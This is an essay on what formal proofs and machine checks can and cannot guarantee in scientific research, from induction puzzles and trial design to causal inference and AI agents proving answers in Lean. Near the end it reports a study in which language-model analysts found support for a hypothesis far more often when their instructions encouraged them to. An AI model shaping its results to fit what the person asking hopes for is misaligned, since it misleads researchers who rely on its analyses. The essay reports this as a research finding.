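In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". With 2050 as the cut-off date, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds that miners will dig up in 2051.

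The two hypotheses have the same logical form, so a rule based only on the form of the hypotheses and the evidence can't be used to choose between them. Goodman argued that "grue" is no more artificial than "green", even though its definition includes a date. He imagined people who grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours. For them, "green" is the word that needs a date, because it means "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen".

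Goodman proposed that we prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions. A program could look up how often people have used a word, but no proof shows that choosing familiar words leads to true hypotheses.

The axioms in AI-Descartes exclude grue-like laws of orbits because Newton's laws contain no date on which gravity changes. But every observation that supports Newton's laws fits equally well with a version in which gravity doubles in 2050, so the same problem arises when choosing the axioms.

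### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed that every computable method of learning from observations fails to learn some pattern that a computer could generate. In a simplified version of the argument, the observations are a string of 0s and 1s, and the method is a program that reads the string so far and gives the probability that the next digit is 1.

To defeat the method, run it before writing each digit. If it gives 1 a probability above one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.

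Laplace's rule sets the probability that the next digit is a 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of digits so far + 2). We can build a string that the rule predicts badly by writing 0 whenever this probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. The probability is 1/2 before the first digit, so the first digit is 1. It is then 2/3, 2/4 and 3/5, so the next three digits are 0, 1 and 0, and the string continues to alternate forever. The pattern is easy to spot, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half.

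A programmer could add a routine that detects alternating digits. The improved method is still a program, so the same recipe produces a different string that defeats it. A computer can generate that string too, because the recipe only involves running the method and writing down the opposite.

The argument doesn't show that any particular method works badly in practice. Each string it uses is constructed to defeat one method, and there is no reason to think that nature produces such strings. The argument also applies to people if human reasoning is computable.

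Putnam also described a way to do better by taking hypotheses from outside the method. A scientist accepts one proposal until an observation refutes it, then moves on to the next one that fits the observations so far. If anyone proposes the true pattern, this procedure will eventually settle on it. A machine can carry out the procedure, but the procedure includes no guidance on what to propose.

### Bayesian and Solomonoff replies

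Bayesians reply that evidence was never supposed to choose a hypothesis by itself. In their view, a scientist starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and revises it by Bayes' rule. For two rival hypotheses, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under the first ÷ probability under the second)

"Green" and "grue" give the same probability to everything that anyone will observe before 2050, so until then the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. A scientist who starts at a million to one in favour of green will stay at those odds, which is sensible but comes entirely from the prior. The prior matters less when hypotheses make different predictions about data that scientists can collect now, because enough data will outweigh almost any starting odds that are not zero.

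Many Bayesians are content to treat the prior as a matter of judgment, which makes it one more premise in any formal check.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to leave nothing to judgment. It covers every pattern a computer could generate and gives each L-bit program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler patterns start with more weight. If the observations follow any computable pattern, the total error of its predictions is finite even over an endless string, so a string of Putnam's kind cannot keep making it predict badly.

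It escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can calculate it. Working out the weights exactly would require solving the halting problem. Researchers can use computable approximations, but for each one, Putnam's recipe produces a string that the approximation fails to predict.

Solomonoff's prior also depends on the programming language. If the green hypothesis takes 10 bits to write in one language and the grue hypothesis takes 20, the prior favors green by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" built in, the lengths and the odds could be reversed.

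Defenders of the approach point out that a program written in one language can run in another using a translator of fixed length. Switching languages therefore changes the odds between hypotheses by a limited factor, which enough data can overcome. This works for hypotheses that predict different data, but data collected before 2050 can't distinguish the hypothesis that emeralds are green from the hypothesis that they are grue, so the choice of language decides between them.

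### Norton's local facts

John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), denies that good inferences from data share a universal form. He compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91 °C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is good.

The difference is that bismuth is an element, and samples of a pure element generally have the same melting point, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. According to Norton, facts like these justify every sound inference from data, and they vary from one subject to the next.

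Critics object that chemists learned about the uniformity of elements by induction, and that this inference needs a further fact to justify it, and so on without end. Norton replies that the facts of science support one another, like the stones of an arch. A Bayesian can also accept his examples and say that the local facts are already in the prior.

Norton's account fits what AI-Descartes does for orbits. AI-Descartes's axioms are local facts about gravity and motion, and a machine can use them to judge a formula that the data alone would leave in doubt. A biologist would have to supply different axioms. Cory-Wright likewise holds in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that no universal framework can verify every scientific claim.

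### Truth and worth

A hypothesis can be very probably true and still not worth testing. Suppose a laboratory can test either a slight variant of an existing blood pressure drug or a drug that works by a new mechanism. All the figures in the first three rows of this table are invented:

| | Variant | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it works | 80% | 5% |
| Time to test it | 1 month | 12 months |
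| Value if it works | 1 | 200 |
| Expected information per month | 0.72 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Expected value per month | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The expected information is how much uncertainty a perfectly reliable test would remove. For a hypothesis with probability q, it is −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q), which is largest, at one bit, when q is one half. The variant scores about 30 times higher than the new mechanism on this measure. The new mechanism has a slightly higher expected value, but if the laboratory's director valued it at 150 instead of 200, its score would drop to 0.63 and the variant would score higher.

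A formal check can confirm every calculation in the table, but not the probabilities or values used in them. The probabilities are guesses about experiments that nobody has done, and the values depend on what the laboratory is for. A company, a public funder and a patient could each put a different number in the third row.

The choice of hypothesis matters much less when tests take little effort. OpenAI could try its model on thousands of mathematical problems without first working out which were most promising. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that finding candidates is the main difficulty when an exact test takes little effort, as it does for many mathematical counterexamples. Where no such test exists, people still have to judge whether an idea is new and significant.

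### The backlog of untested hypotheses

AI has made it easier to generate hypotheses but not to run most experiments. In *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift towards safer questions. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

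Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey had not looked at the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. He expects AI to help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, and he thinks the hard part is deciding what the score should reward. Scoring for feasibility favours small, safe projects, and about half of the respondents said that AI was already pushing their own work towards such projects.

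AI systems can be good at picking hypotheses even though no formal rule guarantees it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, chose two candidates from his own expertise, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to compare Peltz with Co-Scientist, and the company selected the example itself, but it shows that a ranking can be useful without a proof behind it. Peltz also supplied the question that Co-Scientist worked on, which seems to be common. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it for directions to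 explore, but when they were developing a specific research question, they typically brought the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

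## Designing experiments and collecting data

Once a team has chosen a hypothesis, it has to decide how many patients to recruit, who gets which treatment, what to measure and which results would count against the hypothesis. A machine can check much of this work if the researchers accept some premises, such as the size of the effect and a diagram of what causes what. Measurements are harder to check because they are themselves premises in the argument.

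### Sample size

The pilot trial of the blood pressure drug had four patients in each group. To plan a full trial, the team picks a significance threshold, usually 0.05, and a power, which is the probability of a significant result if the drug works. The team also needs a value for d, the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' blood pressure.

The difference between two groups of n patients has a standard error, its typical random deviation, of √(2/n) in the same units. By the normal approximation, the result is significant if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that line. So d must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives

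n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

If d is 0.5, n comes to just under 63, so the team recruits 63 patients per group. (A t-test needs 64, because it also has to estimate the standard deviation from the data.)

Lean can check all of this except the value of d. If the true effect is 0.25, it is only 1.40 standard errors in a trial of this size, so the power is about 29%. Restoring 80% power would take 252 patients per group. The pilot can't show which value is right, because with four patients per group its standard error is 0.71, larger than either value. The team could instead set d to the smallest effect that would matter to patients, but doctors and patients may disagree about what that is.

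### Randomisation code

The specification for a lottery is that every possible drug group must be equally likely. A common programming mistake violates it. A program for the pilot trial would make this mistake if it went down the list of eight patients, swapped each one with a patient picked at random from the whole list, and gave the drug to the first four.

A counting argument shows that this program is unfair. It makes eight choices with eight options each, so it has 8⁸ = 16,777,216 equally likely runs. There are 70 possible drug groups, and 16,777,216 is not divisible by 70, so some groups must come up more often than others. The correct program picks each swap only from the patients it has not yet passed. It has 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 equally likely runs, and each of the 70 groups results from exactly 576 of them.

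The proof assumes that the random choices are fair and independent. Software usually generates them from a seed, and a 32-bit seed can take about 4.3 billion values. The full trial has roughly 6 × 10³⁶ ways to pick 63 of its 126 patients, so almost all of the possible groups could never occur. This rarely matters in practice, but the theorem that every group is equally likely is false for the actual program.

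No proof about the code can establish what happens on the ward. For example, a nurse who can see that the next patient will get the placebo may hold back someone who looks especially ill.

### Machine-readable predictions

Many researchers now preregister their studies by filing a plan before they collect data. Plans in ordinary prose leave researchers some freedom in how to interpret them later. *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigor by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine-Readable* (Lakens and DeBruine, 2021) proposes writing each prediction so that a computer can evaluate it.

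Their approach can be tried on an experiment that tested whether people are more generous to those who look like them. Twenty-four people played a money game with partners whose faces a computer had blended with either the player's face or a stranger's. The experimenter counted how often players trusted a partner with money and how often they repaid a partner's trust. Resemblance increased trust but not repayment. The original report counted this as support for the hypothesis, but it had not specified beforehand whether an increase in only one of the two measures would be enough.

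A machine-readable version removes the ambiguity. For each measure, a program computes a 97.5% confidence interval for the average difference between the two kinds of partner. The rules are:

- **Supported:** for at least one measure, the interval lies above 0 and its upper end is above 0.2, the smallest difference of interest.
- **Falsified:** for both measures, the upper end is below 0.2.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

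The intervals were 0.02 to 0.98 for trust and −0.51 to 0.43 for repayment, so the program reports that the prediction is supported. Before any data exist, a machine can also check that the rules never count a result as both support and falsification. Support requires at least one upper end to be above 0.2, while falsification requires both to be below it.

The file doesn't show that the rules suit the hypothesis. The hypothesis is about generosity in general, while the test covers only one game and one set of faces. Yarkoni (2020) argues in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that the verbal and statistical versions of a hypothesis must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that most tests in psychology don't meet this condition.

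### Causal diagrams and the do-calculus

When researchers can't assign treatments at random, they may have only hospital records, in which doctors chose each patient's treatment for their own reasons. Experts used to judge whether such records were enough to work out a treatment's effect, but a computer can now determine this for any given causal diagram.

A causal diagram has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, with no loops. In 1995 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published the do-calculus, three rules for reasoning with such diagrams. In its notation, P(success | A) is the success rate among patients who got treatment A, and P(success | do(A)) is what the success rate would be if doctors gave A to everyone. The effect of A is identifiable if the diagram and the observed data together determine P(success | do(A)).

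In outline, the rules allow three changes to a formula:

- **Rule 1:** drop an observation that provides no further information about the outcome.
- **Rule 2:** replace an action, such as do(A), with the observation that a patient got A, if the two are linked to the outcome only through A's own effects.
- **Rule 3:** drop an action that doesn't affect the outcome.

Each rule has an exact condition, which a program tests by deleting certain arrows and checking whether any open path still connects two sets of variables.

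A famous set of records covers 700 patients with kidney stones, half of whom had open surgery (treatment A) and half a keyhole operation (treatment B):

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better for both small and large stones but worse overall, because it went mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, although Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace it to Karl Pearson in 1899, half a century before Simpson's paper.

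Suppose the diagram has arrows from stone size to treatment, from stone size to success, and from treatment to success. The do-calculus then gives the effect of A in three steps:

1. By ordinary probability, P(success | do(A)) is the sum, over small and large stones, of P(success | do(A), size) × P(size | do(A)).
2. By rule 3, P(size | do(A)) equals P(size), because the treatment doesn't affect how large the stone was beforehand.
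3. By rule 2, P(success | do(A), size) equals P(success | A, size), because among patients with stones of the same size, only the treatment's own effects link it to success.

The adjusted success rate for treatment A is the average of its rates for small and large stones, weighted by how common each size is among all 700 patients. There were 357 small stones and 343 large ones, so the rate for A is (357 × 93.1% + 343 × 73.0%)/700, or about 83%. The same calculation for B gives 78%. Treatment A is better, as *Causal Confirmation Measures* also concludes after adjusting for stone size.

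If the rows of the same table instead stand for low and high blood pressure after treatment, with every number unchanged, the arrow runs from treatment to blood pressure. No arrow now points to the treatment, so by rule 2, P(success | do(A)) equals P(success | A). The success rate is 78% for A and 83% for B, so B is better. Part of B's benefit comes from moving patients into the low-pressure group, and adjusting for blood pressure would hide that part.

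Both derivations are correct, and Lean could check either one. The data can't show which diagram is right, because both have an arrow between every pair of variables and so fit any table of counts. In larger diagrams, a missing arrow often implies that two variables are unrelated once others are held fixed, and data can refute that. For the kidney stones, choosing the right diagram depends on knowing that the size of each stone was set before the doctors picked a treatment.

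Randomisation gives researchers a much stronger reason to accept a causal diagram. If a lottery alone decides who gets the drug, the patients' health cannot affect which treatment they get, so the diagram has no arrow from health to treatment. The absence of that arrow is still a premise, but the team has made it true through the design of the experiment and doesn't have to argue for it.

### When the answer is "not identifiable"

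The kidney stone diagram leaves out any other factor that might have influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, such as the patients' general health. If the records don't include such a factor, the diagram must show it as a hidden common cause of treatment and success. The treatment's effect is then no longer identifiable, because a treatment that works and a useless one that doctors gave to healthier patients can produce exactly the same records.

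Researchers can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect even when a hidden cause influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug works only by lowering a hormone level, and patients' unmeasured health influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, but affects the hormone only through the drug. Researchers can then estimate the drug's effect on the hormone, estimate the hormone's effect on recovery among patients who made the same choice about the drug, and combine the two. Pearl called this the front-door criterion, and few people would find it by intuition.

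Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, describe an algorithm that takes a diagram and returns either a formula for the effect or the answer that the effect is not identifiable. They proved that the algorithm is always right and that every formula it finds can also be derived with Pearl's rules. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl independently proved the same result, with minor technical restrictions. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) extends it to effects within a subgroup, such as patients with large stones. If the algorithm answers that the effect is not identifiable, no statistical method can extract it from those records without further assumptions.

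Do-calculus is not complete for every collection of datasets. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) gave the first formal definition of completeness for the calculus and confirmed the earlier completeness results. They also considered arbitrary collections of partial datasets, each covering only some of the variables. For one diagram with four observed variables and one hidden variable, they showed that three such datasets determine a quantity that no sequence of the rules can derive. So when the rules fail to derive a quantity from such a collection, the data may still determine it.

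Even when an effect is not identifiable, a proof can limit how wrong a conclusion might be. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a hidden factor with two levels produces the whole gap in success rates between the treatments. The gap then equals the difference in success rates between the levels, multiplied by the difference in how common one level is in the two treatment groups. The second difference can't exceed 1, so the hidden factor must change the success rate by at least as much as the gap. This is one form of Cornfield's inequality, which *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* applies to the kidney stones. The gap there is 5 percentage points, and the success rates for small and large stones, 88% and 72%, differ by 16 points, so stone size is strong enough to matter. The inequality rules out weak hidden factors as the whole explanation for a gap, but strong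 ones may still exist.

### Where a number came from

Once the trial is running, the team can use digital signatures to check that the numbers in its data file are the ones the instruments produced. Software in the blood pressure monitor computes a fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored in the monitor. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this monitor signed this exact record, as long as nobody has stolen the secret key.

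If each record also contains the fingerprint of the one before it, removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. A researcher could then not delete the records of the three patients who fared worst without the deletion being detectable. But checking the chain can't reveal that a patient was never measured.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) extends this idea from single records to conclusions. In Ren's system, a language model answers questions about a table, but only trusted software can look up the cells. For each lookup, the software issues an attestation that records the query and the result. The model then has to prove its answer in Lean from these attestations, which it can't create itself. If Lean's kernel rejects every attempt, the system gives no answer.

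An attestation covers only what is in a cell, such as the name "Alabama" in a certain row. A claim about the world, such as "Alabama has the highest rate of HIV infection", also needs a premise about what the rows and columns mean. Ren's system takes these premises from a list prepared and audited beforehand for each table.

The system correctly answered all 120 questions that already had formal versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model it uses, got 114 right with the same tools but no kernel, and 107 with only the table. When the model had to write the formal version of each question itself, 84% of the answers were correct, and 3.3% of cases failed because it mistranslated the question.

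Ren also tested the system on tables with false entries, including one that gave Italy's gross domestic product as $50. In 20 questions about such tables, Sonnet with tools but no kernel followed the table 16 times and otherwise answered from memory, while the full system followed the table every time. This is the right behavior for a check on where numbers come from, but it means the system produced machine-checked proofs of conclusions drawn from an absurd figure. Ren's guarantee explicitly excludes errors in the source data and in the premises about what the table means.

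### What a number measures

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up the rising moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) recounts that officers dismissed the alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The signal was real, so a signed record of it would have passed every test of provenance, even though it wasn't a measurement of missiles.

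An instrument is valid if it measures the intended quantity. In the drug trial, a signature can't show that a reading is too high because the cuff was too small for the patient's arm, or because the patient's blood pressure rises whenever a doctor takes it.

Researchers can formalise part of the question by treating the reading and the true value as separate variables. Suppose a test detects 90% of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If 12% of a population test positive and r is the true rate of disease, then

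0.12 = 0.90 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r)

which gives r = 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%. A machine can check this correction, but the 90% and the 5% come from an earlier study that compared the test with some other test and took the other test as the truth.

Automated laboratories face the same problem. Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues presented in 2009, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and logged them in a formal language. A program could use the log to trace any of Adam's conclusions to individual measurements of growth. But Adam measured growth by how much light a culture blocked, and the log couldn't show whether living yeast had blocked it.

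More recent systems leave this kind of premise to people. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes one test in which AI agents could request surveys to estimate the number of fish in a simulated lake, but a human had to approve the assumptions that linked the surveys to the population.

### Programs, models and the world

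Smith told the story of the moon at a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war to argue that proofs of correctness guarantee less than they seem to. Software controls things in the world, but its designers have to describe the world through a model that leaves most of it out. The warning system's model left out the moon, so the alarm would still have gone off even if someone had written a formal specification from that model and proved that the program met it.

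Smith argued that a proof of correctness compares two descriptions, the program and its specification, both written in terms of the model. He proposed calling the result "relative consistency". The proof doesn't address how the model relates to the world, and Smith held that there was no theory of that relation. Simulations don't help, because they use the same model. In trial design, for example, a statistician can simulate 10,000 trials to confirm a power calculation, but if the simulated patients follow a normal distribution and the real ones don't, all 10,000 will be misleading in the same way.

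The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about running programs, which are physical processes. He wrote that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform was "not even a theoretical possibility". He was disputing Hoare's claim that pure deduction could in principle reveal every consequence of executing a program.

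In a furious letter printed in March 1989 under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers replied that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, since nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had done so. He added that he did not think verification useless, only that nobody should pursue it believing it can guarantee performance. By then the two sides disagreed less about what proofs can do than about what people had claimed they can do. One of the ten, Nancy Leveson, later stated Smith's position almost word for word. As egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, points out, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

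*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019) gives a short refutation of the claim that it is impossible to prove that a real, running program meets a specification. Verification compares a program with a specification, so if everything satisfies the specification, a one-step proof shows that the program does too. This is correct, but a specification that rules nothing out doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a program is safe.

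In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Barwise agrees that a proof applies to a mathematical model and tells us about a physical computer only as far as the model fits. But he points out that this is true of all applied mathematics, and people still calculate satellite orbits even though the calculation is not a proof about a physical satellite. A proof's value depends on how good the model is. Models of computers are unusually good, but models of their users and the places where they are used are much worse.

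Barwise's reply offers less reassurance about experiments than about software. Engineers build logic gates to behave like the model and discard those that don't, but patients are not designed to fit a normal distribution or a causal diagram. The gap between model and reality that Barwise could treat as small for a computer may therefore be large in a clinic.

The best evidence about that gap comes from using the system in real conditions, which Smith thought no proof could replace. Experimenters routinely do this with a positive control, which here is a third group of patients who take a drug already known to lower blood pressure. If the trial detects no fall in that group, something is wrong with the cuffs, the patients or the procedure, even if every proof about the design is correct.

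## Interpreting results and judging their importance

After a team runs a trial and analyzes the data, it still has to say what the result means. Part of that work is deduction. In November 2026, Medvedev and colleagues, three chemists in Moscow, made the most thorough attempt so far to have a machine check the deduction.

### Premises that a person approves

In their system, an AI agent receives a scientific question in ordinary language. It builds a mathematical model, separates the facts it was given from the assumptions it added, and derives an answer in Lean, revising the proof until Lean accepts it. The system then shows the assumptions and the conclusion to a scientist as Lean code. If the scientist rejects any of them, the agent tries again with the scientist's comments. The scientist doesn't have to read the steps in between, because Lean has checked them.

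The chemists tried the system on four questions: how likely the next ball from a box is to be black, how many fish live in a lake, when a cook should add salt to heating water so that it boils soonest, and how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Two agents worked on each question separately, one based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. In each cell below, the Claude agent's figure comes first.

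| Question | Lines in the whole proof | Lines the scientist read | Rounds of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls in a box | 363 and 289 | 23 and 24 | 2 and 2 |
| Fish in a lake | 428 and 207 | 97 and 39 | 6 and 2 |
| Salt in water | 329 and 273 | 41 and 27 | 5 and 5 |
| Cooling coffee | 115 and 273 | 25 and 16 | 1 and 4 |

The scientist read between 6% and 23% of each proof. Seven of the eight runs needed more than one round of review. All eight ended with a proof that Lean and the scientist accepted, and Medvedev and colleagues counted all eight answers as correct.

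These are simple questions by the standards of research. In a room at 20 °C, the coffee starts 70 degrees above its surroundings and must cool to 40 degrees above them. By the textbook law of cooling, the difference shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵏᵗ, so the time is ln(7/4)/k. Both agents derived this formula but used different values of k, partly because Claude assumed that the mug stores no heat and GPT-6.1 Sol did not. Claude's answer was about 22 minutes and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 30 to 32. The scientist approved both sets of premises.

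The answers for the simulated lake were further apart. Claude proved that the expected number of fish was between 5,870 and 5,880 under its main assumptions, but this result depends heavily on how easy the fish are to detect. If they are easier to detect than Claude assumed, the figure drops to about 2,830, and if they are harder to detect, it rises to about 17,000, six times as many. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated about 3,400, with a range of 2,554 to 4,399 that excludes Claude's main figure. The agents requested their own surveys, so they may have had different data.

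None of the four questions involved conflicting studies or rival theories. The eight runs did not test whether a scientist would notice a plausible but false premise. Reviewers also have to be able to read Lean, and the chemists expect future researchers will need to learn it or a similar language.

### Fifty balls in a box

The question about the balls shows how much can depend on how one premise is read. A box held 50 balls, some black and some white. Someone drew ten without putting them back, and all were black. Across boxes of this kind, the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

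Suppose a machine fills each box, making each ball black with probability p, and p varies from box to box. The standard deviation of 0.1 could then describe either p or the actual fraction of black balls in each box. These are different because even if p were exactly 0.75 for every box, chance alone would give the fractions a standard deviation of about 0.06.

Statisticians often describe an unknown probability such as p with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). After ten black balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is (a + 10)/(a + b + 10). Only the values of a and b depend on the reading:

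- **The 0.1 describes p.** Then 0.75 × 0.25/(a + b + 1) = 0.1², which gives a + b = 17.75 and a = 13.3125. The chance is 23.3125/27.75, or about 0.840.
- **The 0.1 describes the boxes.** Then 0.75 × 0.25 × (a + b + 50)/(50 × (a + b + 1)) = 0.1², which gives a + b = 28.4 and a = 21.3. The chance is 31.3/38.4, or about 0.815.

Both agents chose the second reading, which fits the wording of the question better, and both answered 313/384, the exact value of 31.3/38.4. But the first derivation is just as valid, and Lean would accept it too. To decide which answer to use, a reviewer has to ask whoever supplied the 0.1 what they measured.

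The beta distribution is a premise. Suppose that out of every 24 boxes, 7 contain 30 black balls, 15 contain 40 and 2 contain 45. The mean and the standard deviation across boxes are still exactly 0.75 and 0.1, but after ten black balls the chance that the next is black is only about 0.789. The question doesn't rule this out. The agents had to add an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the scientist had to decide whether it was reasonable.

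### Missing explanations and wider conclusions

A reviewer can judge the premises on the screen, but the most serious problem may be a missing premise. In the pilot trial of the blood pressure drug, the four largest falls in pressure all occurred in the drug group. Suppose the team considers two explanations. The result has a probability of 1/70 if the drug does nothing and, say, 1/2 if it works. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a 97% probability that the drug works.

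Now suppose a colleague points out that the drug causes dry mouth. Patients who noticed it may have guessed that they were getting the drug and relaxed, which would lower their blood pressure even if the drug had no direct effect. If this explanation has a starting probability of 10%, the other two split the rest equally, and this explanation also makes the result 50% likely, the probability that the drug works drops to 80%.

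Lean could check both calculations, but the first assumes that one of two explanations is true, and checking it would not reveal a third. The team could add "something else" to the list, but they would then need to know how likely the result is under an explanation nobody has thought of, which nobody can calculate.

Scientists deal with this by ruling out rival explanations one at a time. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, point out that a significant test result shows at most that two groups really differ. Researchers still have to rule out invalid measurements and confounders (other factors that could have produced the difference). Each elimination can be a deduction that a machine could check. For example, if patients given a placebo that also causes a dry mouth show no fall in blood pressure, the colleague's explanation fails. But people who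 know the subject supply the list of rival explanations.

Extending a result to new cases also requires a premise. The pilot trial supports a conclusion about other patients only if they resemble these eight in the ways that matter. Medvedev and colleagues' system helps because an agent can't complete its proof without stating such a premise. In the salt problem, GPT-6.1 Sol fitted a formula to published measurements and had to assume explicitly that the formula held over a wider range of temperatures. In the lake problem, Claude had to assume that its calibration of the survey method would hold in the field. An ordinary paper might have left both assumptions unstated. But Lean can't show that they are true, and the scientist who approves them may also lack data from outside the original range.

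### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

Competent researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data and hypothesis. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team got the same immigration figures and survey data, the latter collected in 31 mostly rich countries between 1985 and 2016. The teams reproduced results from a published study, then submitted a plan for their own analysis before running it. The organisers promised co-authorship to every team that finished, whatever its result, so nobody had an incentive to produce a striking one.

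Seventy-one teams reported numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. About 25% of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts. About 17% were positive and significant, and the other 58% were not significant. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and concluded in the other 12 that the data could not test it.

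Breznau and colleagues then tried to find out why the results differed. They identified 166 decisions that teams had made, such as which countries to include, and analysed the 107 that at least three teams shared. These explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most another 1.2%. The share of a team's estimates that supported its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so teams must have interpreted similar numbers differently.

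Formal checks would have removed some of the disagreement. The organisers couldn't reproduce several teams' findings because the code contained mistakes or didn't match the model the team had intended, and some of those teams' results changed as a consequence. But most of the differences were between defensible plans, and proving that each program carries out its plan wouldn't remove them.

One explanation is that the question was too vague. *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* (Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2025) discusses the study that made this method popular, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Some analysts looked for a simple statistical association, while others tried to isolate racial bias by the referees. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 epidemiology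 study of the same type, cites a reanalysis that found four interpretations of the referee question. On this view, much of the disagreement would disappear if the organisers specified which quantity the teams should estimate.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested this with AI systems in place of human teams. They gave four language models three datasets, each with a hypothesis and an exact quantity to estimate. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed an audit by another AI system, but the results still differed. For the hypothesis that people who watch more television news hold less consistent political views, for instance, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. An exact question therefore doesn't settle how to handle missing data, which other variables to adjust for or how to calculate the uncertainty.

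The share of audited analyses that supported the hypothesis also depended on the instructions. It was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when they openly encouraged the model to look for support than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Most of that gap came from the encouragement, since describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

Analysts sometimes disagree less than this. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams or individuals analysed the same recordings of brain activity, made with infrared light. At least 80% of them agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

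### Listing every reasonable analysis

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports the whole spread of results. This is the most systematic way to formalise the problem, since readers no longer have to trust one team's choices. AI agents have also made it much less laborious. But someone has to decide which choices are reasonable, and *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's criticism that most multiverse analyses never justify the alternatives they include. Poor alternatives widen the spread and can make a solid result look fragile.

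In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI agents re-created published findings, tried alternative analyses and scored how much each one mattered. A co-author with medical expertise then examined five of the high-scoring cases from one of the agents. In two of them, the alternative would have changed the published conclusion but was probably less defensible than the original analysis. The other three only qualified the conclusions slightly.

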